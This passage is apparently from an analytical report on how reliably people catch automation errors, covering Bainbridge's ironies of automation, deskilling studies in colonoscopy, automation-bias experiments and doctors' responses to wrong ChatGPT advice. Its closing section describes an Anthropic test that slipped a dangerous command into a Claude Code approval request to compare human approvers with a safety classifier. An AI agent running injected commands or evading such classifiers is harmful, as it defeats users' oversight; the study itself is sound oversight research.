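Once someone discovers a failure, a person usually has to fix it, and the loss depends partly on how well that person can still do the work. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where operators had moved from running equipment by hand to watching a computer run it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. When he takes over, he may overcorrect and set the process swinging. He then finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from an equipment fault or from his own misjudged adjustment. He also usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than average.

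People also lose knowledge, because they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She also observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing, whereas someone who has to act quickly after an alarm knows almost nothing about its current state. Similarly, a clerk who pays suppliers herself knows which invoices are in dispute and who has recently changed banks. If she has only been pressing "approve", she'll need to find this out while 40 misdirected payments move from one account to another.

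*Ironies of Automation* gives a reason to expect these costs to grow over time, though it is a short argument based on other people's experiments and doesn't measure them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company loses those skills sooner if it decides that a reliable system no longer needs anyone who can do the job without it.

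Removing such people saves money at once, but the company may not notice the higher L until something fails. Suppose the manufacturer employs a second clerk, at $40,000 a year, who can run the payments by hand. After a serious fault, the manufacturer would have to switch the system off for a week. That week would cost $5,000 in overtime if she were there to run the payments, and $500,000 if she weren't, because suppliers would go unpaid and stop delivering. If such a fault happens once in ten years, losing her adds an average of $49,500 a year to the expected loss, which is more than her salary. If it happens once in 20 years, the company saves money on average by letting her go. These numbers are invented too, but any company that plans to cut its fallback staff can do the same calculation with its own.

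Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the obvious remedy where stopping a process is simple and cheap. A payment system is easy to stop, but stopping it is cheap only while somebody can still pay the suppliers without it. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

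### Colonoscopists after exposure to AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure how doctors perform without an automated aid after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The researchers used records from four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

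The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance.

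If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, it would lead doctors to miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000 examinations without AI. The resulting loss is harder to estimate, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after) and doctors found too few cancers to compare (in six patients before and eight after).

The doctors were not randomly assigned to get used to AI, so the study leaves other explanations open. The most serious is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that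 doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. Budzyń and colleagues note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. That could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

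van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, accepted the result but disputed its meaning. They proposed that doctors with a reliable aid practise detection less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. In their view this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, so they recommended regular work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

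A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase, and the increase almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

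Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting decline, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The evidence is therefore too weak to put a number on lost skill in any estimate of L. It does suggest testing people's unaided skill during the period when they use the system, because they would have to take over then if it failed.

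### Why flying became safer

Over the past half-century, airliners have become far more automated and fatal accidents per flight much rarer, so more automation doesn't have to mean greater losses. Pilots seem to have lost some skill, but evidently not enough to outweigh everything else that made flying safer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation had diminished pilots' manual flying skills.

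An airliner crash is no less harmful than it used to be, but airlines have kept the average loss from an automation failure low because nearly all such failures end with the crew flying the aircraft by other means and landing it. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot immediately, and if it disconnects by itself, a warning alerts them within seconds. The people who take over are always in the cockpit, and there are normally two of them. Regulators require crews to practise emergencies regularly in simulators, including many that most pilots will never face in the air. Investigators publish the causes of accidents, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

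Bainbridge recommended simulator practice of this kind for failures that leave people a little time to respond. She also suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Airlines and their regulators have accepted that expense. An accounts department that installs a payment system to save money is less likely to pay its clerk to make payments by hand one day a month.

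Engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved over the same period, so the fall in accidents doesn't measure how much automation contributed. But it does show that automating more of a dangerous job doesn't have to increase the total loss.

### Why past losses mislead

In October 2011, ten months before the router failed, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether it had enough controls to stop mistaken orders from any of its systems. A manager who had used the 2011 loss to estimate the next one would have underestimated it by a factor of about 60.

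Losses like these may be heavy-tailed, which means that very large ones are rare but still make up much of the total. The average of past losses is then a poor estimate of L, because it depends mostly on whether the record includes a very large loss. Suppose that 99% of escaped errors cost $1,000 and 1% cost $1 million, so the true average is $10,990. A company with 50 escaped errors on record has a 61% chance of having no $1 million error among them, and would then estimate the average at $1,000, about one-eleventh of the true average. If the record includes exactly one, the estimate would be nearly $21,000, almost twice the true average. At the rate in the table, the manufacturer would need about two years to record 50 escaped errors.

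The standard mathematical example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $100, the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is (100/x)^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss is $100 × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep rising as more losses are recorded. With α at 1.1, half of all losses are below $190, but the average is $1,100 and the largest 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the total.

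If α is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the average loss nearly doubles, to $2,100. An estimate of α from 50 losses has a standard error of about 0.16, so the company could not tell these two values apart, or even be confident that the average is finite. Nobody knows whether losses in a payment office follow this curve, and 50 losses would not be enough to find out.

Limiting the loss makes the estimate far more stable. The table shows the average loss for three values of α, with no limit and with a control that caps each loss at $10,000.

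| α | Average loss with no limit | Average loss with a $10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1,100 | $469 |
| 1.05 | $2,100 | $511 |
| 0.95 | No finite value | $618 |

With the limit in place, the manufacturer can be quite wrong about the tail and still get a usable figure for L. Without a limit, it should estimate L from what the system could do before anyone stopped it, regardless of past losses. If the system can send 100 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each, and nobody would notice a fault for four hours, a single fault could cost $4 million. A limit of $10,000 on each payment would not change that figure. The manufacturer needs a limit on the total the system can send in a day, and the bank or the software has to enforce it.

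## How well people catch errors in conventional automation

The previous section assumed that the clerk would catch 80% of errors while the payment system made many, and only 15% once it made few. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this for decades, mostly on people supervising conventional automation such as autopilots, alarms and electronic checklists. Some of their experiments measure the catch rate, d, directly. Others measure how well people do a job by hand after the automation breaks down, which matters more for the loss, L. Reviews often combine the two as "automation failure", which has caused part of a long dispute in the field.

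### Watching a computer that watches the gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants tracked a moving target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. A gauge went wrong sixteen times every ten minutes. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault, but when it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key. The researchers warned everyone that the computer was imperfect and told them to concentrate on the other two jobs.

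For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 out of 16 faults or 9 out of 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups started out catching similar shares of the faults the computer missed, but from the second ten-minute block onwards the group with constant reliability caught significantly fewer. The group with varying reliability was catching more than 80% after the fourth block. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

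Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when people's only job was to watch the gauges, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. How many errors a clerk catches may therefore depend on whether she also has other work, such as answering the phone.

People whose computer missed two faults per block and people whose computer missed seven did not differ significantly in the share of those faults they caught. Whether the computer's reliability changed did make a difference. The research therefore does not prove that people catch fewer errors when errors are rarer, although with so few participants, a moderate difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. If the two groups really caught the same share, the less reliable computer left three and a half times as many faults uncaught. Even the more reliable computer missed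 one fault in eight, a far higher error rate than that of a payment system that errs once in 1,000 payments.

### When errors are rare

Research on visual search gives more direct evidence about rarity. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for target objects in artificial images of baggage. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and they have also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers, too, notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

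Even with a four-fold increase in the miss rate, people miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare. Suppose that people miss 8% of targets when half the bags contain one, and 32% when one bag in 100 does. In 1,000 bags, they would miss 40 of 500 targets in the first case and about three of ten in the second. This matches the previous section, where the share of escaped errors rose and their number fell.

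Miss rates can be high in absolute terms too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory studies in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contained a target. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% among radiologists and up to 95% among baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of the misses by these professionals, because some tumours hardly show on an image and some hidden weapons are very hard to recognise.

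The clerk's job is more like a radiologist's than a gauge-watcher's. A gauge can return to normal while the operator is looking elsewhere, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A row in a list of payments also stays until the clerk moves on. She decides when she has looked long enough, and after hundreds of harmless rows, she may get into the habit of deciding quickly. One explanation of the prevalence effect is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to lapses of attention instead. In that study, 60 people searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images, and the researchers tracked how often their minds wandered.

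Making people slow down did not improve their detection of rare targets in a later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which suggests that haste is not the whole problem. The experiments also tested six other remedies, including having two people search together and adding common targets to the rare ones. The only remedy that improved detection was short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms. In the payment office, the equivalent would be a few minutes of practice on invoices with many known errors, after which the clerk might catch more frauds but also hold up more honest suppliers.

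*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* showed that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned them more money than common ones, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward. Telling the clerk that fraud is expensive is therefore unlikely to make her as alert to a rare fraud as to a common one.

### Wrong instructions in the cockpit

Automation can also recommend the wrong action. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

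The pilots' catch rate was 25% with the automated checklist, which means 75% chose the wrong engine. But 25% chose the wrong engine without it, so only the difference of 50 percentage points counts as the effect of automation. Similarly, if the clerk approves a wrong payment, the company needs to know how often she would have made such a payment unaided before it blames the system.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both silent failures and wrong recommendations, again in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had none. The participants without a computer monitored better. Those with one tended to miss events that it didn't announce (omission errors). They also made commission errors by following its recommendations when these contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

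Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of making this error. In weak automation bias, someone follows the machine without looking at easily available evidence, while in strong automation bias, they have seen the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They cite later work by Skitka and colleagues (2000), who found only a weak relation between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions than people. This suggests that people make these errors to save effort rather than because they trust the machine too much, at least where evidence takes some trouble to find. More time may help a clerk who doesn't open the supplier's letter, but it won't help one who opens it, notices that the address is odd and pays anyway in the belief that the system must know best.

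Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested whether automation misleads people less when it only reports a condition than when it also recommends a response. Pilots in the study met ice during a simulated flight. One display reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. According to the summary in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), both displays increased the number of correct decisions when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted the display, and the drop was greater with the display that recommended a response.

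Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a military command task. Wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one best decision, and less when it only organised the information. Neither aid in these experiments acted on its own. The manufacturer's system may therefore lead the clerk to miss more errors if it displays "pay this invoice" instead of "this invoice matches the order", even though she still sends every payment by hand.

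### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated space capsule

Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments in which engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The experiments are unusually informative because the software recorded everything the students checked. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify its cause, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure stable for a minute while the repair took place. They also had two small side tasks.

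In the first experiment, 56 students trained for a session and came back on another day to work through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 always worked by hand. The other three groups had an aid during the middle three blocks. It gave one group a diagnosis and another a diagnosis with a list of actions. For the third, it also carried out the actions once the student confirmed. This last arrangement is a human gate, at level 5 of the scale in the first section. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

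Among students with the simplest aid, 42.9% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% of those with the list of actions and 35.7% of those with the aid that acted. These differences amount to one or two students in each group, so they may be chance. Only one of the 14 students without an aid (7.1%) misidentified the same fault. Errors therefore increased as soon as the aid offered a diagnosis, and having it take over later stages caused no detectable further harm. The conflict with Sarter and Schroeder is less clear than it seems, because all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, whatever else they did.

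Even so, an aid made the students more accurate overall. Those with an aid identified nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, while those working by hand got about 9% of them wrong. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses per student with an aid and 1.7 without. Removing the aid because of its wrong diagnosis would therefore lead to about four times as many errors. The comparison would change if the aid's rare errors did much more harm than the students' ordinary ones.

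The records show that 7 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log showing that the clerk opened both the invoice and the supplier's letter would therefore not prove that she had compared the account numbers.

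The students with the aid that acted were also the quickest to accept a diagnosis, taking about 21 seconds against 28 in the other two groups. They skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults, which required them to try something in the system and watch the result. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used almost the same simulation with an aid that acted by itself after a fixed time unless the student vetoed it, and their students spent more time checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the fixed delay may matter, because students could not speed up the repair by pressing a button sooner. They also warn that differences in time pressure and practice make the earlier result hard to interpret. Still, that result raises the possibility that people are sometimes more attentive when they have a veto with a fixed delay than when they have an approval button, although with a veto the action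 goes ahead if nobody is there.

The second experiment tested the effect of seeing the aid fail. It involved 88 students, who used only the aid that acted. Half the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it made another mistake.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 missed the error | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
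| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing one failure raised the catch rate from about 80% to about 95%. The length of the run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected one. Students who had seen an early failure needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust, but they checked almost everything throughout (97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students).

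Of the 11 students who missed the final error, 6 hadn't checked all the necessary readings. Another 4 had checked them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which fit the wrong diagnosis, although the actual reading was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. This strong form of automation bias was rare here, but 11 people are too few to say how rare it is elsewhere.

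The same aid misled 36% of students in the first experiment and 20% of students in the second who had no earlier experience of failure. The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. Using either number as the value of d for a new system would imply far more precision than the evidence supports.

### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments on the degree of automation had produced mixed results, so a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them, from fields such as aviation, process control and drone supervision. It tested whether more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

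Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the systems from less to more automated and the results from worse to better, counting two results as tied unless they differed significantly. It calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if the result improves with every step in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step and 0 if there is no overall trend. The table shows the averages.

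| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on side tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on side tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
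| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect: with more automation, performance improved while the system worked but declined when people had to take over. Both average effects differed significantly from zero. The improvement was more consistent than the decline, which appeared in only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown. The evidence was weaker for workload and for situation awareness, which means knowing what the process and the automation are currently doing. Several experiments showed no effect on these measures, and a few showed the opposite effect.

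Tau also doesn't measure how much performance changed. A value of −0.34 could come from people taking two seconds longer or from their losing control of the plant, so it can't be used in the formula for expected loss. The second row measures how well people coped with an obvious breakdown, not the catch rate, because in those experiments the automation stopped completely and people had to do its work themselves. The last row is the closest measure of d. It combines omission and commission errors, which were counted as signs of poor situation awareness, with questionnaires and other tests.

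The meta-analysis also found that performance after a breakdown declines most when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that varied automation across this step, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who only receive choices are less ready to take over. If that is right, the harm begins when the machine recommends an action, before it executes anything, and a company whose clerk only approves the machine's recommendations has already passed the critical step.

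However, the figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. The results for the separate experiments imply that only two of the six contributed to it, both from the same Berlin group. One of these, the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, doesn't support a critical step at that point. When the students had to work by hand again, those who had received only a diagnosis and those who had also received a list of actions both kept the oxygen level more stable than before. Only the students whose aid had carried out the actions failed to improve, so the disadvantage in that experiment appeared between selecting actions and executing them.

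Sarter and Schroeder and Rovira and colleagues provide the better evidence of harm when automation recommends an action, because they measured decisions people made on wrong advice. Together, the experiments suggest several thresholds for harm. A wrong diagnosis already misleads people, a wrong recommendation may mislead them more, and letting the machine do the work gives them less practice at doing it themselves. The manufacturer has no good reason to treat one of these steps as safe and the next as dangerous.

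The meta-analysis concluded that no degree of automation brings the benefits without the drawbacks, and it rejected the simple rule that medium automation is best. It still recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to return to manual work would be a serious concern.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Most of the participants in these experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected that the results might not hold for professionals in complex workplaces, and they reported evidence from a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three experienced operators worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system. They followed the procedures manually, much as they would on paper, in one condition and with three higher degrees of automation in the others. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

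The crews handled the valve no worse with more automation, and a questionnaire on situation awareness suggested that they understood the situation better. But the operators reported feeling more out of touch under higher automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance and concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

The team behind the meta-analysis replied in 2020 with five objections:

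- The valve failed, while the automation that guided the crew through the procedure went on working.
- The questionnaire asked which readings were important, so an operator could do well on it without knowing whether the valve was open.
- Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings, which supported the effect.
- Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study had no measure of performance in normal operation, so it could not test a trade-off between normal operation and failure.

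The first objection is the most important one for estimating d. An aid that helps people deal with faults in a plant should make them better at it, as long as the aid is right. Similarly, when the manufacturer's system correctly flags forged letters, the clerk will probably stop more frauds than she would alone. But her success in those cases doesn't show what she would do when the system accepts a forgery.

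Jamieson and Skraaning continued the argument in 2023. They proposed 13 categories of automation failure so that researchers could specify what had failed, and argued that anyone who predicts an effect on human performance must prove it. A later critic accepted that a stuck valve is a fair example of the failures operators meet, but agreed with the other four objections. The critic added that crews probably expected a valve to stick after the first scenario, that they had no competing tasks, and that the display may have shown clearly what the automation was doing, which other researchers have found to reduce such problems.

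The critic also identified a loss of situation awareness or of involvement in the task in 58% of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation that Gawron (2019) had collected. This is good evidence that experienced pilots have the problem too. It can't show that more automation makes the problem more frequent, because the collection leaves out the flights on which crews noticed a fault and dealt with it.

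Other small studies leave the question just as open. Defenders of the lumberjack effect read several statistically insignificant trends as support, including one from a study of 20 experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better with a working aid than by hand. They appeared to do worse with a failing aid than by hand, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). An insignificant result in such a small sample neither establishes an effect nor rules one out, and critics of the nuclear study can't reasonably object to small samples only when they dislike the results.

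Expertise alone doesn't resolve the dispute. Professional pilots followed wrong advice in the engine-fire and icing experiments. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than less experienced ones. Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias either, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in medical work such as reading heart traces even when people had nothing else to do.

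The results conflict much less once one separates the kinds of failure that researchers have studied.

| What fails | What the person has to do | Payment office | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process, while the aid works | Use correct help | The system flags a forged letter | Nuclear simulator: no decline with more automation |
| The aid, completely | Do the work by hand | The system is down on payday | Meta-analysis: usually a decline with more automation |
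| The aid, silently | Notice a missing warning | The system doesn't flag a forged letter | Gauge experiment: low catch rate when reliability is constant |
| The aid, by giving wrong advice | Doubt it and check | The system recommends paying the fraudster | Engine-fire, icing and space-capsule experiments: many people comply |

A realistic experiment that could settle the matter would need professionals working under their usual workload, an aid that is itself wrong, and enough crews to detect a moderate difference. The aid would have to fail only once or twice per crew, since people who expect failures behave differently. The experiment would therefore be expensive, because each crew would provide only one or two useful observations.

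### What a designer may infer about the catch rate

The experiments that report how many people resisted wrong advice give a wide range.

| Experiment | Share who caught the wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Engine fire, automated checklist | 25% | 75% avoided the error with a traditional checklist |
| Space capsule, first experiment | 57% across the three aids | 93% identified the fault without an aid |
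| Space capsule, second experiment | 80% with no earlier failure | 95% after one earlier failure |

Suppose 0.5% of payments are wrong and each error the clerk misses costs $1,000. The expected loss per payment is then $3.75 if the clerk catches 25% of errors and $0.25 if the clerk catches 95%. This 15-fold difference is too large for the manufacturer to assume a catch rate in the middle. It should calculate the loss at both rates, and if the decision to let the system prepare payments depends on which rate is used, it should measure the clerk's own catch rate before going further.

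The company can be more confident about whether some factors raise or lower the share of errors the clerk catches. She will probably catch a smaller share if errors are very rare, if she has other work to do while checking, or if checking takes several steps. She will probably catch more if she has seen the system fail. Warnings are a poor substitute for that experience, since the students in the space capsule knew that the aid could be wrong and many still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The company also should not assume that d will stay at its value from the first week, when everyone was still suspicious of the new system.

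These results support neither a catch rate near 100% nor one near zero for a person who approves the output of a system that is usually right. A reviewer who catches half the errors halves the loss from them, which may be well worth her time where L is large.

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the low error rates of very reliable systems, so they use errors that are far more common. Researchers need around 100 errors to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If errors occurred once in 10,000 actions, participants would have to review about a million actions between them, which would take nearly 2,800 hours at ten seconds each. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, instead analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a mobile game about baggage screening. Players' detection rate kept falling as targets became rarer, even when they appeared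 in far fewer than 1% of searches. Experiments with more frequent errors therefore probably overestimate the catch rate for a very reliable system.

Manzey and colleagues also point out that complacency and loss of skill develop over months or years at work, while their experiments had to simulate this in a few hours. They think their results may underestimate how hard it is to return to manual work. Other differences could help people catch more errors in practice. The clerk knows her suppliers, can ask a colleague and will have to explain a large loss to her manager, whereas a student in a simulation faces few consequences for missing an error.

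The errors also differ. In the space capsule, the readings always contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so a student who checked them properly was certain to catch it. A competent fraudster makes the letter, the invoice and the account name agree, so the clerk can carefully check everything on her screen and still approve the payment. To find the evidence against it, she would need to phone the real supplier.

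## How well people catch errors in AI advice and AI agents' actions

Older automation usually gave advice in a few words, such as which engine to shut down. A language model can support a wrong answer with several paragraphs of confident reasoning. This may make people more likely to accept the answer, but none of the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested that directly. Researchers have measured how often people follow wrong AI advice and, more recently, how often they stop an AI agent that is about to do something harmful.

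### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for testing how far doctors defer to ChatGPT when they diagnose patients. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could read ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

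*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who received unaltered AI recommendations with doctors who received partly wrong ones. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with partly wrong ones.

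These averages cover all six patients, but ChatGPT's recommendation was wrong for only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, doctors chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when ChatGPT's was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest never saw the wrong advice, so the drop was probably larger among those who did. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning cues beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

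The 2025 trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. The engine-fire experiment in the previous section allowed that second comparison because some of its pilots used a traditional checklist.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

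| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. A hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known that some of its radiologists were more than twice as likely as others to resist a wrong suggestion.

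### Experts doing their own work

Experiments on AI advice have produced conflicting results on how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found it with four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks and asked them to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more of the nine had recruited people with medical training but gave them a task outside their usual work, labelling medical articles by topic.

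Three studies tested experts on tasks they perform in their work and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. These counts are approximate, because the subtotals for the studies that found automation bias add up to ten, not nine. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

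This is encouraging for the manufacturer, whose clerk knows her suppliers and cares whether the money arrives. But the effects of expertise and motivation are hard to separate from the difficulty of the task, since most of the studies that found automation bias asked people for predictions, which are harder to check than claims about the present. Reading mammograms is also part of a radiologist's own work, yet even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

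In the survey's studies that automated a whole analysis, the system either suggested a conclusion (level 4 of the scale in the first section) or carried it out after a person approved (level 5). These studies provide no evidence about systems that act unless someone intervenes.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code on its user's computer. With manual approval, it asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, an automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two modes, using 1,053 paid professional testers in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous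 command could not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

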